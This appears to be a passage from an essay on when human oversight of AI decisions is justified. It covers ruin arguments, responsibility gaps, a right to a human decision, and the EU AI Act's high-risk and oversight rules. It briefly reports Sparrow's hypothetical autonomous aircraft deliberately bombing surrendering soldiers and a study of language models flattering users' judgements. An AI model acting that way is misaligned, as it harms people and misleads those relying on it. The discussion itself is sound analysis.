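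Their argument about ruin is different because they apply it even when the probabilities are known and small. Ruin is a loss from which nobody can recover, such as a gambler losing his last dollar or a species going extinct. Someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end. If the risk is one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and over 99% after 50,000. Approving each risk separately because it is small is therefore a mistake.

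Suppose that losing $10 million would bankrupt the invoice company. If it makes four such payments a year with an error rate of one in 1,000, its chance of going bankrupt this way within 25 years is nearly 10%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors reduces that to about 4%.

Ruin also ends all later gains, which the company should count as part of the loss. If it would otherwise have earned another $50 million, a fatal error costs $60 million, and the review threshold falls from one in 1.2 million to one in 7.2 million. That is a good reason for more caution, but an agent could still in principle be reliable enough to act without review.

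Taleb and colleagues go further and treat total, permanent harm as infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no benefit can outweigh. But this calculation can't justify an imperfect reviewer either. If the reviewer cuts the chance of an infinite loss from 0.1% to 0.04%, the expected loss is still infinite, so the reviewer seems to add nothing. It is sensible to prefer the lower chance of ruin, but that means comparing probabilities again. Taleb and colleagues themselves treat some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that the Earth has survived for over three billion years.

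Repetition makes ruin nearly certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If a system has a 1% chance of causing ruin in its first year and the risk halves every year, the total risk stays below 2% however long the system runs. The argument is therefore weaker for systems that keep getting safer, if someone can show that they are.

Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for harm that could spread across the world and never be undone, so one company's bankruptcy wouldn't qualify. In 2014 they wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops but accepted ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power. Earlier writers had used modified crops and nuclear power as examples to defend maximin, and Sunstein thinks those examples now look badly out of date. This suggests that people can be too quick to decide that a particular technology threatens ruin, though it doesn't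 refute the general argument.

### Probability neglect

People may also demand a precaution "whatever the probability" because they are too frightened of the outcome to think about probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes this tendency and cites experiments with arsenic and electric shocks, as well as public reactions to abandoned waste dumps and anthrax. In one such experiment, people read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause. The amount they would pay to eliminate the risk didn't change when the risk varied tenfold.

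People can also worry too little. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein argues that people are much more likely to protect themselves if someone reminds them of cases where things went wrong. A company might therefore let its agent make payments of any size without approval for years, then require approval for even small purchases the week after a competitor loses $10 million.

A frightened person may have good reasons for wanting a precaution. One way to find out is to ask whether she would still want the check if the agent were 1,000 times more reliable, and what she would give up to keep it. If she would give up just as much at any level of reliability, she may be neglecting probability. If she says that nobody could show the agent was that reliable, she has a serious argument, but it is about uncertainty rather than the size of the harm.

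### Planning around chemical plants

European governments face a similar choice when they decide what people may build near chemical plants. *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe* (Christou, Gyenes and Struckl, 2011) compares how they decide. Until 2003, France planned for the worst credible accident. Planners allowed no urban development where they estimated it could kill people, and kept vulnerable groups and denser housing out of a wider zone where it could cause irreversible injury. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom instead considered a range of accidents and combined the probability of each with its consequences.

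Under the French method, planners did not have to calculate how often a tank would burst. Probability still affected the result, because they first had to decide whether each accident was credible, though they did not have to express that judgement as a number. They could leave out any accident that seemed extremely unlikely. Christou and colleagues consider this essential, because planning for every conceivable accident could prevent all development near the plants.

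France introduced its new approach by law in 2003, two years after an accident at a plant in Toulouse killed 30 people. Planners now consider how likely an accident is, and can relax the restrictions if an owner shows that the plant has become less likely to have one. They can use broad bands, such as between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years, which are much easier to defend than an exact figure. The approach also rewards owners for investing in safety, whereas a rule based only on the worst accident gives them a reason to store less chlorine but not to fit more reliable valves.

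The Netherlands has moved partly in the opposite direction. It doesn't allow new homes, schools or hospitals where the risk of death from an accident exceeds one in a million per year. Since 2024 it has also used "attention areas", where people indoors might not have enough protection in an accident, even an improbable one. Industry and local governments wanted to exclude places from these areas if the risk was below one in 100 million per year, according to a set of memos from the Dutch infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van IenW, *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden*, 2023). Officials advised against this.

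The responsible minister took their advice. Her letter to parliament, Ministerie van IenW's *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023), explains that at about a third of companies, the proposed boundary would have fallen within the company's site or just outside it. Municipalities could then have ignored safety when planning the surrounding area, even though an accident could affect people there.

An attention area requires the municipality to consider the danger when it plans something new, but doesn't ban building there. A different layout might make the whole area safer at little cost. The possible harm determines where officials have to think about safety, but they can still consider probability when they decide what to build. Human approval of payments can work the same way. The amount determines which invoices a person examines, and she then judges whether each one looks wrong.

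This approach still has drawbacks. *Land-use planning around Seveso sites in the Netherlands* (Marroni, Casson Moreno and Landucci, 2026) assessed all 395 Dutch sites covered by the European rules on major chemical accidents. It found that adding attention areas made little difference to the constraints for fires and explosions but considerably enlarged the restricted areas for toxic releases. For planning purposes, the Dutch rules cut off toxic-cloud areas at 1,500 metres because municipalities can do little useful beyond that distance.

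### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The people who work on American nuclear weapons are trained and screened, yet none of them may work on one alone. This seems to be the clearest case of a rule based on the size of the possible harm. The Department of Defense justifies special treatment of these weapons partly by citing their destructive power and what an accident or unauthorised act could do.

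But the rule's stated purpose also refers to ways a person could fail. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says it is meant to stop a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". That covers malice as well as mistakes, and presumably coercion too, since a loyal expert might sabotage a weapon if someone threatened her family. Even a perfectly competent person could therefore have a nonzero probability of error, if error includes deliberate and coerced acts.

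The exceptions support this reading. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-104* (2013) allows one member of a team of three or more to be briefly out of sight, for example in a lavatory, if the place gives no access to the weapon. The weapon is still just as destructive, but that person can't do anything to it from there. Personnel may also break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens their safety or the weapon's security, when waiting for a second person could itself cause harm.

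A good record doesn't rule out malice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers never to assume their staff are too loyal to become a threat. It cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

Regulators don't always adopt a two-person rule when the stakes are high. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed one in 2011 for people handling sensitive nuclear material, to make theft less likely. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, the commissioners shelved the proposal indefinitely.

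The two-person rule therefore seems to reflect very high stakes combined with a small chance of error, malice or coercion that nobody can measure well. This is a strong reason to require a second check, but not necessarily a human one. The second party has to notice a wrong action and be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. Another AI system could do this if its failures were independent enough of the first system's, though that independence would be hard to show if both came from the same developer.

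### Stakes as a practical rule

An organisation can still have good reason to write an oversight rule that mentions only the size of the harm, because whoever applies the rule needs to know in advance which cases it covers. The amount is printed on the invoice, but measuring the agent's error probability on invoices of that kind could take years.

The amount is also harder for an interested party to understate. A vendor that wants to sell its agent, or a manager who wants to cut the cost of clerks, can commission a test that makes the agent look reliable, and few people at the company could find the flaw in it. But neither can plausibly claim that a $10 million invoice is for $10,000. The Dutch attention areas have a similar advantage. The Ministerie van IenW says they responded to demand for something simpler than the existing calculations of group risk, which only specialists could understand.

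But people argue about the size of harm, and they can get around limits based on it. Dutch companies wanted the ministry to calculate toxic-cloud areas using the ventilation of ordinary homes. The ministry took account of buildings such as schools and hospitals, which need more ventilation and so let in more of the gas. At the invoice company, a manager who disliked the $1 million limit could ask a supplier to split a $10 million bill into 11 parts, each below the limit, so the rule would have to treat linked payments as one.

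A limit based on size will require checks on some payments that don't need them, such as transfers between the company's own accounts, and miss some smaller payments that do. The head of finance can accept this because the limit is easy to apply and she doubts anyone could show that an agent is reliable enough to handle payments above it. If someone did show that an agent was reliable enough against both fraud and ordinary mistakes, she would need a different reason to keep approving those payments herself.

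## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on errors

A non-error reason for a human decision is one that would still hold if the system never made a mistake. For example, even if the head of finance were convinced that an agent never pays a wrong invoice and that no fraudster can fool it, she might still want to approve the $10 million payments herself, perhaps because the company's owners expect a named person to answer for them.

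Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on errors are usually weak for payments. They are stronger when the decision is about a person, such as whether to send someone to prison or stop their unemployment benefit. Many depend on the kind of decision and hardly at all on the size of the possible harm, so they can apply to a small benefit claim but not to a $10 million invoice.

"Never made a mistake" is also harder to define for such decisions. Auditors can check whether a company owes the amount on an invoice, but they can't look up the correct length of a prison sentence. Some arguments for a human decision are about who may settle questions like this.

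### Nine roles for a human

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill when they require human involvement, and complain that lawmakers rarely specify which they want. One person often fills several roles, and not all of them are meant to make the system more accurate. The table sorts the roles by how they would change if the system made no errors.

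| Role | What the person is there to do | If the system never erred | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, ill-fitting or biased decisions | Ends | Size of the harm |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, in an emergency | Remains for outages | Size of the harm |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Remains | Kind of decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Remains | Kind of decision |
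| Accountability | Take the blame or the legal liability | Mostly ends | Both |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about AI | Remains as a symbol | Neither |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Remains if speed itself does harm | Size of the harm |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Remains | Neither |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Remains | Neither |

A decision can risk great harm without being the kind that calls for a human. A failure to shoot down incoming missiles could kill many people, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a missile has no claim to a human decision. By contrast, they think that dignity and the giving of reasons might justify keeping a human judge in criminal sentencing, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

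People often give one reason for keeping a human decision when they also have another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs, for example, tend to argue that they catch errors. If that were their only reason, a more accurate system would satisfy them.

Conversely, stories about errors sometimes make people think that a human decision is valuable in itself. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. Human review reduced the errors, but the people who were still wrongly accused needed a more accurate decision, whether a human or a machine made it.

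The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but needn't be able to change it, and someone who is there to take the blame needn't be able to do either.

### Someone to answer for the decision

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and otherwise the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement because neither party can predict its behaviour. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting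 for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

His examples all involve something going wrong. If a lift never stranded anyone, there would be nothing to blame anyone for. The responsibility gap he describes therefore makes errors worse, but it isn't a reason for a human decision that holds without them.

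Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a case meant to exclude mistakes. An autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers with no targeting error or confusion about its orders, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that the programmers can't answer for choices the machine learned to make, that the commander can't answer for a machine he didn't control, and that nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to make choices but too young to answer for them.

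The aircraft hit its intended target, but the attack was still a war crime, so a flawless system would not have carried it out. The part of Sparrow's argument that still holds is his claim that someone must take responsibility for every death in war as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. This requirement would apply even to a lawful killing by a perfect weapon, and to one death as much as to 50.

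The usual reply is that whoever deploys the system can be held responsible for what it does. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that Joseph Kony is clearly responsible for the killings carried out by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver drive alone is negligent.

They accept that a smaller gap remains, of a kind societies already live with. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain conditions, which a once-in-300-years flood may exceed. If the bridge collapses, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger one could do more good elsewhere. A company that sells a malaria drug is responsible for the hallucinations it sometimes causes, but may not deserve blame for them.

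In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can already distribute responsibility. For commercial products, *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it.

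Sparrow objects that blaming the commander would make her answer for things she couldn't control. The objection is weaker if she volunteered, knew the risks and could have refused to deploy the machine. More importantly for oversight, none of these replies requires a person to approve each action. The invoice company could make its head of finance answerable for every payment the agent makes, including those she never sees.

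Putting a person in the loop can make accountability worse. Crootof and colleagues describe people who act as "liability sponges", who absorb blame without having had real power, and "moral crumple zones", who absorb it in a way that protects the system and its designers. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed this in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

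Still, a person who is accountable only for deploying a system can give only a general explanation, such as "We tested it and it was better than our judges." That is a good answer for a taxpayer but a poor one for a prisoner who asks why she was sentenced to eight years.

### The claimed right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four kinds of argument for such a right: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the machine's reasoning, and side effects on society. He concludes that none justifies a general right.

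He argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. One study of domestic violence cases estimated that relying on an algorithm instead of judges could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. Critics dispute whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person. If they are right, that is a reason to doubt the algorithm, but it doesn't show that judges can predict it.

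The argument from participation is that people should take part in important decisions about themselves, even if doing so doesn't change the outcome. Huq replies that a criminal defendant usually takes part through a lawyer, under rules she may find as baffling as any algorithm. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. An official may rank people hurriedly, dislike them for bad reasons, or make them discuss their failings in front of a powerful stranger, so someone applying for help with a debt might well prefer a machine.

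A person might also want a human decision because they hope for mercy. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it. This seems to be a good objection to a right to a human decision, but a society could still choose to keep officials who can show mercy.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Shany (2023) assesses the proposed right to a human decision by looking at how advocates justified earlier human rights. They relied partly on moral claims and an analysis of the problem, but also on broad political support. By that standard, the right might gain recognition even if Huq's objections are sound.

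Two objections to machine decisions withstand criticism better than the rest. The first is that a machine bases its decision about a person on what other people did. Huq cites research by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which some people thought it unfair to base an important decision on past data at all. Even a perfect prediction would not satisfy them, because a defendant who will reoffend hasn't done so yet. But human judges also generalise from past cases, and they do so less consistently than machines.

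This objection differs from the complaint that the machine lacks information, though the two are easy to confuse. Crootof and colleagues give an example of missing information, in which a system calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate, but a system could do the same if its inputs included the patient's refusal.

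The second objection concerns reciprocity. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call for "role-reversible" judgment, in which whoever judges could in turn be judged. A human judge is subject to the law she applies and could one day be tried under it, but a machine can't go to prison, however accurate its sentences are. This objection clearly doesn't depend on errors. It depends only on the kind of decision, so it applies to a week in jail as well as to 20 years.

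The weakness of this argument is that keeping a human judge may harm defendants. If human judges imprison more innocent people than a machine would, those people suffer for the sake of a relationship with the judge that may mean little to them, particularly if the judge has never had reason to imagine herself in their place. An innocent defendant would presumably choose the more accurate decision, though a guilty one might prefer the judge.

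### Authority and the power to refuse

Making correct decisions doesn't give anyone the authority to make them. A stranger who correctly calculated everyone's taxes, for example, would have no right to collect them. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) divides the legitimacy of government into input, throughput and output, which roughly mean whether citizens have a say, whether the process is sound, and whether the results are good. An AI system that made no errors would guarantee only good results.

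However, citizens can give a system authority without having an official approve each decision. Legislators already enact tax formulas that nobody reconsiders for each taxpayer, and they can repeal those formulas. Authority seems to require that people adopt the rule and remain able to change it.

A human signature may add little to a decision drafted by AI. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment claims. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the process would take five minutes instead of three hours. The referee has official authority, but in five minutes she could hardly form reasons of her own.

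A different argument for human involvement is that it disperses power. A ruler who wants to arrest his opponents needs police officers, clerks and jailers, and any of them might refuse. A machine that is flawless in the sense that it does exactly what its owner wants would not refuse, so using it in their place would concentrate power.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the same jobs, they will probably all comply or all refuse, so the chance that any refuses stays near 10%.

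One refusal may not be enough to stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

Removing people can also remove legal limits that apply only to people. According to Crootof and colleagues, the US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human review of surveillance material because it reasoned that review without a human might not count as a "search" under the Constitution.

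This argument depends more on how much power a system gives its owner than on the harm in any one case. A single wrongful arrest does limited harm, but a system that can make 100,000 arrests without anyone's cooperation could end a democracy, however accurate its past arrests have been.

Relying on people to carry out a government's orders is an imperfect safeguard, because people have carried out most of history's atrocities and officials can also obstruct lawful orders they dislike. Developers could train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened officials do, though whoever controlled the training could remove the refusals. Several systems under separate control would disperse power better than one. Courts can also restrain a government that needs few officials, as long as someone will enforce their judgments.

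Democracies also check people whom nobody suspects. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies make trust possible by building distrust into their institutions, for example through fixed terms of office, separate powers and independent courts. A president with an excellent record still has to leave when her term ends. A jury has 12 members partly because one of them might be corrupt.

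For AI, institutional distrust means that an independent auditor checks a system even when it shows no sign of a fault, and that others check the auditor's work. A government might rotate the auditors of AI systems so that they have less reason to be lenient with a developer to win repeat business. However, each new auditor knows the system less well than the one it replaces.

Institutional distrust is only partly independent of concerns about error, since term limits would lose much of their purpose if people could be certain that no official would ever abuse power. Unlike ordinary oversight based on uncertainty, though, term limits don't end once one official has a good record. They also have to cover her successors, some of whom may behave well only until they have enough power. Like the argument from dispersed power, this reason depends on how much power a position carries, so it applies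 to a system that runs a country's benefits and barely at all to one that buys printer paper.

### Human skill as a reserve

A system that never makes mistakes can still become unavailable. Its supplier might go bankrupt, a government might ban it, or a cable might break. People then have to do the work, but they lose skills they don't practise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that AI is taking over the work that gives people this practice.

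Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals need to consult and disagree with one another, as well as practise alone, to develop expertise. AI can displace those conversations. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. Her argument is mainly theoretical, but it suggests that a hospital should keep teams that discuss cases, as well as individual doctors who can read a scan.

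The case for a reserve depends on how much harm would result if the system stopped. At the invoice company, a week without the agent would delay roughly 1,000 payments. Most suppliers would put up with that, but patients in an emergency department can't wait a week.

Keeping a reserve doesn't require human approval either. The company's clerks could process 1,000 invoices a year (2% of the total) from scratch while the agent handled the rest alone.

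### What people prefer as the stakes rise

Many people simply want a human to make serious decisions. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested how this preference depends on the consequences. Participants at a German university each played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human experts should provide one of six services. Driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files could have serious consequences, while matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather were fairly harmless.

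The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, however serious the consequences. Participants knew this and earned €4 if the service succeeded, on top of a €2 fee. Yet they chose the experts more often when the consequences were more serious. Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people reject the better option most often where success matters most.

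Since the success rates were the same in every scenario, differences in accuracy can't explain the result. But choosing the experts cost a participant only 40 cents on average, and no patient's scan was at stake. People might choose differently if they or their families bore the consequences. The algorithm also failed three times in ten, so the experiment didn't offer participants a flawless system.

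Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), studied legitimacy instead of choice. They gave people short descriptions of public decisions and varied the type of decision, the procedures governing it, the data used and the errors in the outcome. This design can separate the effect of a decision's importance from the effect of errors. Crootof and colleagues report that decisions seemed less legitimate as AI became more involved, but that it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. A government could change how it gets its data without adding a human reviewer.

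People may also prefer humans partly because they have seen algorithms make errors. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a guide for forensic science, describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even in a task where human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. People might therefore object less to a system that never visibly erred.

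Public preference can justify a human decision when the people who want it also bear the risk. A patient who prefers a doctor to a more accurate AI is mostly risking her own health. Preference also matters if it affects whether people obey. *Fair governance with humans and machines* notes that whether people think a procedure is fair affects how legitimate they consider government and whether they comply with the law. An accurate decision may therefore achieve little if everyone ignores it.

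A reason that does not depend on errors can't show that the human decision is better, and it is a weak reason to impose errors on others. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. People made the decisions instead, and they found such pipes far less often. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust their government, but those whose bad pipes stayed in the ground longer because of the change were worse off.

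Preferences also change. Huq suggests that machine decisions that seem dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation. A requirement that rests only on public preference should therefore have an exit condition too, such as a vote every few years.

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) suggests a compromise in which an algorithm makes the first decision and a human expert reviews it only on appeal. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and an algorithm would get 1% wrong while officials would get 4% wrong. If officials decided every claim, they would make 3,000 more errors than the algorithm. If the algorithm decided first and 5% of claimants appealed, officials would review only 5,000 cases, though they could still replace some correct decisions with wrong ones.

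Appeals help only people who know about the decision and can challenge it. Michigan's fraud system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and when they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

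## Laws that require human oversight

Governments now require human oversight of AI in hiring, credit, public benefits, health insurance and therapy. Their laws rarely distinguish doubt about a system's competence from the size of the harm it could do, but the wording often shows which one a duty depends on. The clues are what triggers the duty, the stated reason for it, and whether good evidence about the system could end it.

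The kind of decision an AI system is used for nearly always determines whether the law requires human oversight. In those cases, the requirement applies no matter how well the system performs.

### Risk and "high-risk" in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's amended AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition combines *p* with *L*, much as the review rule does. If a system starts making a tenth as many errors and each does as much harm as before, the risk falls by nine-tenths.

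The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of "high-risk" systems, and a system's error rate hardly affects whether it counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* makes a system high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III. These uses include ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and helping judges apply the law.

Suppose two vendors sell software that ranks job applicants. One product wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates and the other 0.1%. By the Act's definition of risk, the first is about 50 times as risky as the second, but the Act classifies both as high-risk.

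The invoice agent would almost certainly not be high-risk. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, and the Act mainly concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The head of finance could let the agent send $10 million without review without breaking this law. "High-risk" therefore means that certain kinds of harm are possible, not that the stakes are high in general.

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed this route when it amended the Act in July 2026. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Regardless of how often either fails, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the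 category, while software that stops the lift when someone is caught in the door would fall inside.

The same regulation cites bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as reasons for special requirements on high-risk systems. These are mostly doubts about whether AI systems work properly. The Act addresses them with a duty that depends on how a system is used, so a vendor that resolves these doubts about its own system still has the duty.

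### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. That sounds like an opening for a very accurate system. However, Article 6(3) grants the exemption only for four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
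- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

All four conditions for exemption depend on how much the system does, not how well it does it. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify even if it garbled one in 20, while software that ranks the applicants would not qualify even if it never made a mistake. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which roughly means evaluating them automatically from their personal data.

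Vendors decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before they sell the system. They must also register the system and show the documents to the authorities on request.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, with examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. The public had until 23 July to comment, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow them.

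Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the draft, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't in fact overturn its output. Without this passage, a vendor could have avoided the category by hiring someone to click "confirm" and calling the ranking software preparatory.

### How much oversight the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too heavily on such systems. As Bauer points out, the Act requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present at every decision, which is a looser arrangement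 than a human in the loop.

Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system, and risk includes the probability of harm. The vendor whose software wrongly rejects 0.1% of good candidates could therefore argue for lighter oversight than its competitor needs. Perhaps a recruiter could check a sample of the rejections instead of all of them. But the vendor couldn't argue for no oversight, because Article 14 applies to every high-risk system.

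The Act also requires accuracy separately, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the other requirements. This makes sense if nobody can get *p* to zero. The Act therefore requires a person to oversee a system that should already be reasonably accurate.

Regulators will find the duty hard to enforce. They can see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but, as Bauer argues, they can't easily see whether that person can still catch mistakes. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies how to comply or who the person should be. This is a little unfair, because Article 14 is fairly specific about what the overseer must be able to do. But it sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could meet all its requirements with a reviewer who catches 5% of errors.

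### The two-person check on biometric identification

The Act's strictest oversight rule, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a system scans 100,000 people a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000, or ten a day. If one checker catches 60% of these errors, four people a day still face some consequence by mistake. If two checkers must both confirm a match, and each independently catches 60% of the errors, that number falls to 1.6. If the system improved until it wrongly matched one person in a million, there would be one false match every ten days, but the law would still require both checkers.

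EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. That word suggests that lawmakers were thinking about the review cost, *c*. The stakes are still high, since a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation, and the exception doesn't require the system to be accurate. Because the police are among the most likely users of such systems, the strictest rule in the Act may apply mostly to other users.

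### Taking a use off the list

The Act has something like an exit condition, but for uses rather than individual systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can remove a use from Annex III if systems used that way no longer pose any significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It can do this without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object within three months. The Act also requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list needs changing.

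Article 7 gives 11 criteria for the Commission to consider. Most concern the stakes or the position of the people affected, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and whether they can opt out. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Likelihood appears mainly in a criterion about past harm or reported concerns about harm. The systems' accuracy isn't a separate criterion, though more accurate systems would presumably lead to fewer reports.

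The Commission therefore can't exempt the vendor's excellent ranking software alone. It would have to exempt all software that ranks job applicants, including the product that wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates. As long as some products with a listed use are bad, the good ones will probably stay on the list too.

Another criterion is whether a person can override the system. Suppose hiring software has done little harm over ten years because recruiters kept overriding it. If the Commission removed hiring from the list because of that record, it would also remove the legal duty to have recruiters oversee the software. The condition that overall protection must not fall should prevent this, but only if the Commission can tell how much of the good record was due to the software rather than the recruiters.

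The Commission may also add or modify exemptions for minor tasks if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems with listed uses pose no significant risk, but it must delete an exemption when the evidence shows that people need the protection. This is the closest the Act comes to an explicit evidence test.

### When the European duties begin

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, and not because AI systems had become more reliable or less dangerous.

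A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027 can go on selling the same version for years without building in the oversight that Article 14 requires. If it later redesigns the software significantly to fix a serious fault, the duties apply. An older, worse product can therefore face fewer requirements than a newer, better one, and the vendor has some reason to leave the fault in place.

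### Decisions that no person takes part in

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a loan application is refused automatically. The article doesn't require anyone to supervise an AI system.

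Article 22 therefore applies when the stakes are high and no person makes the decision, however well the algorithm works. A lending algorithm that only advises a bank employee isn't covered, even if it is terrible, provided that the employee really decides. Regulators don't accept a token reviewer. The World Economic Forum explains that the reviewer must be allowed to overrule the computer and know enough to judge the case on all the relevant information. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, even if somebody at the lender makes the final choice.

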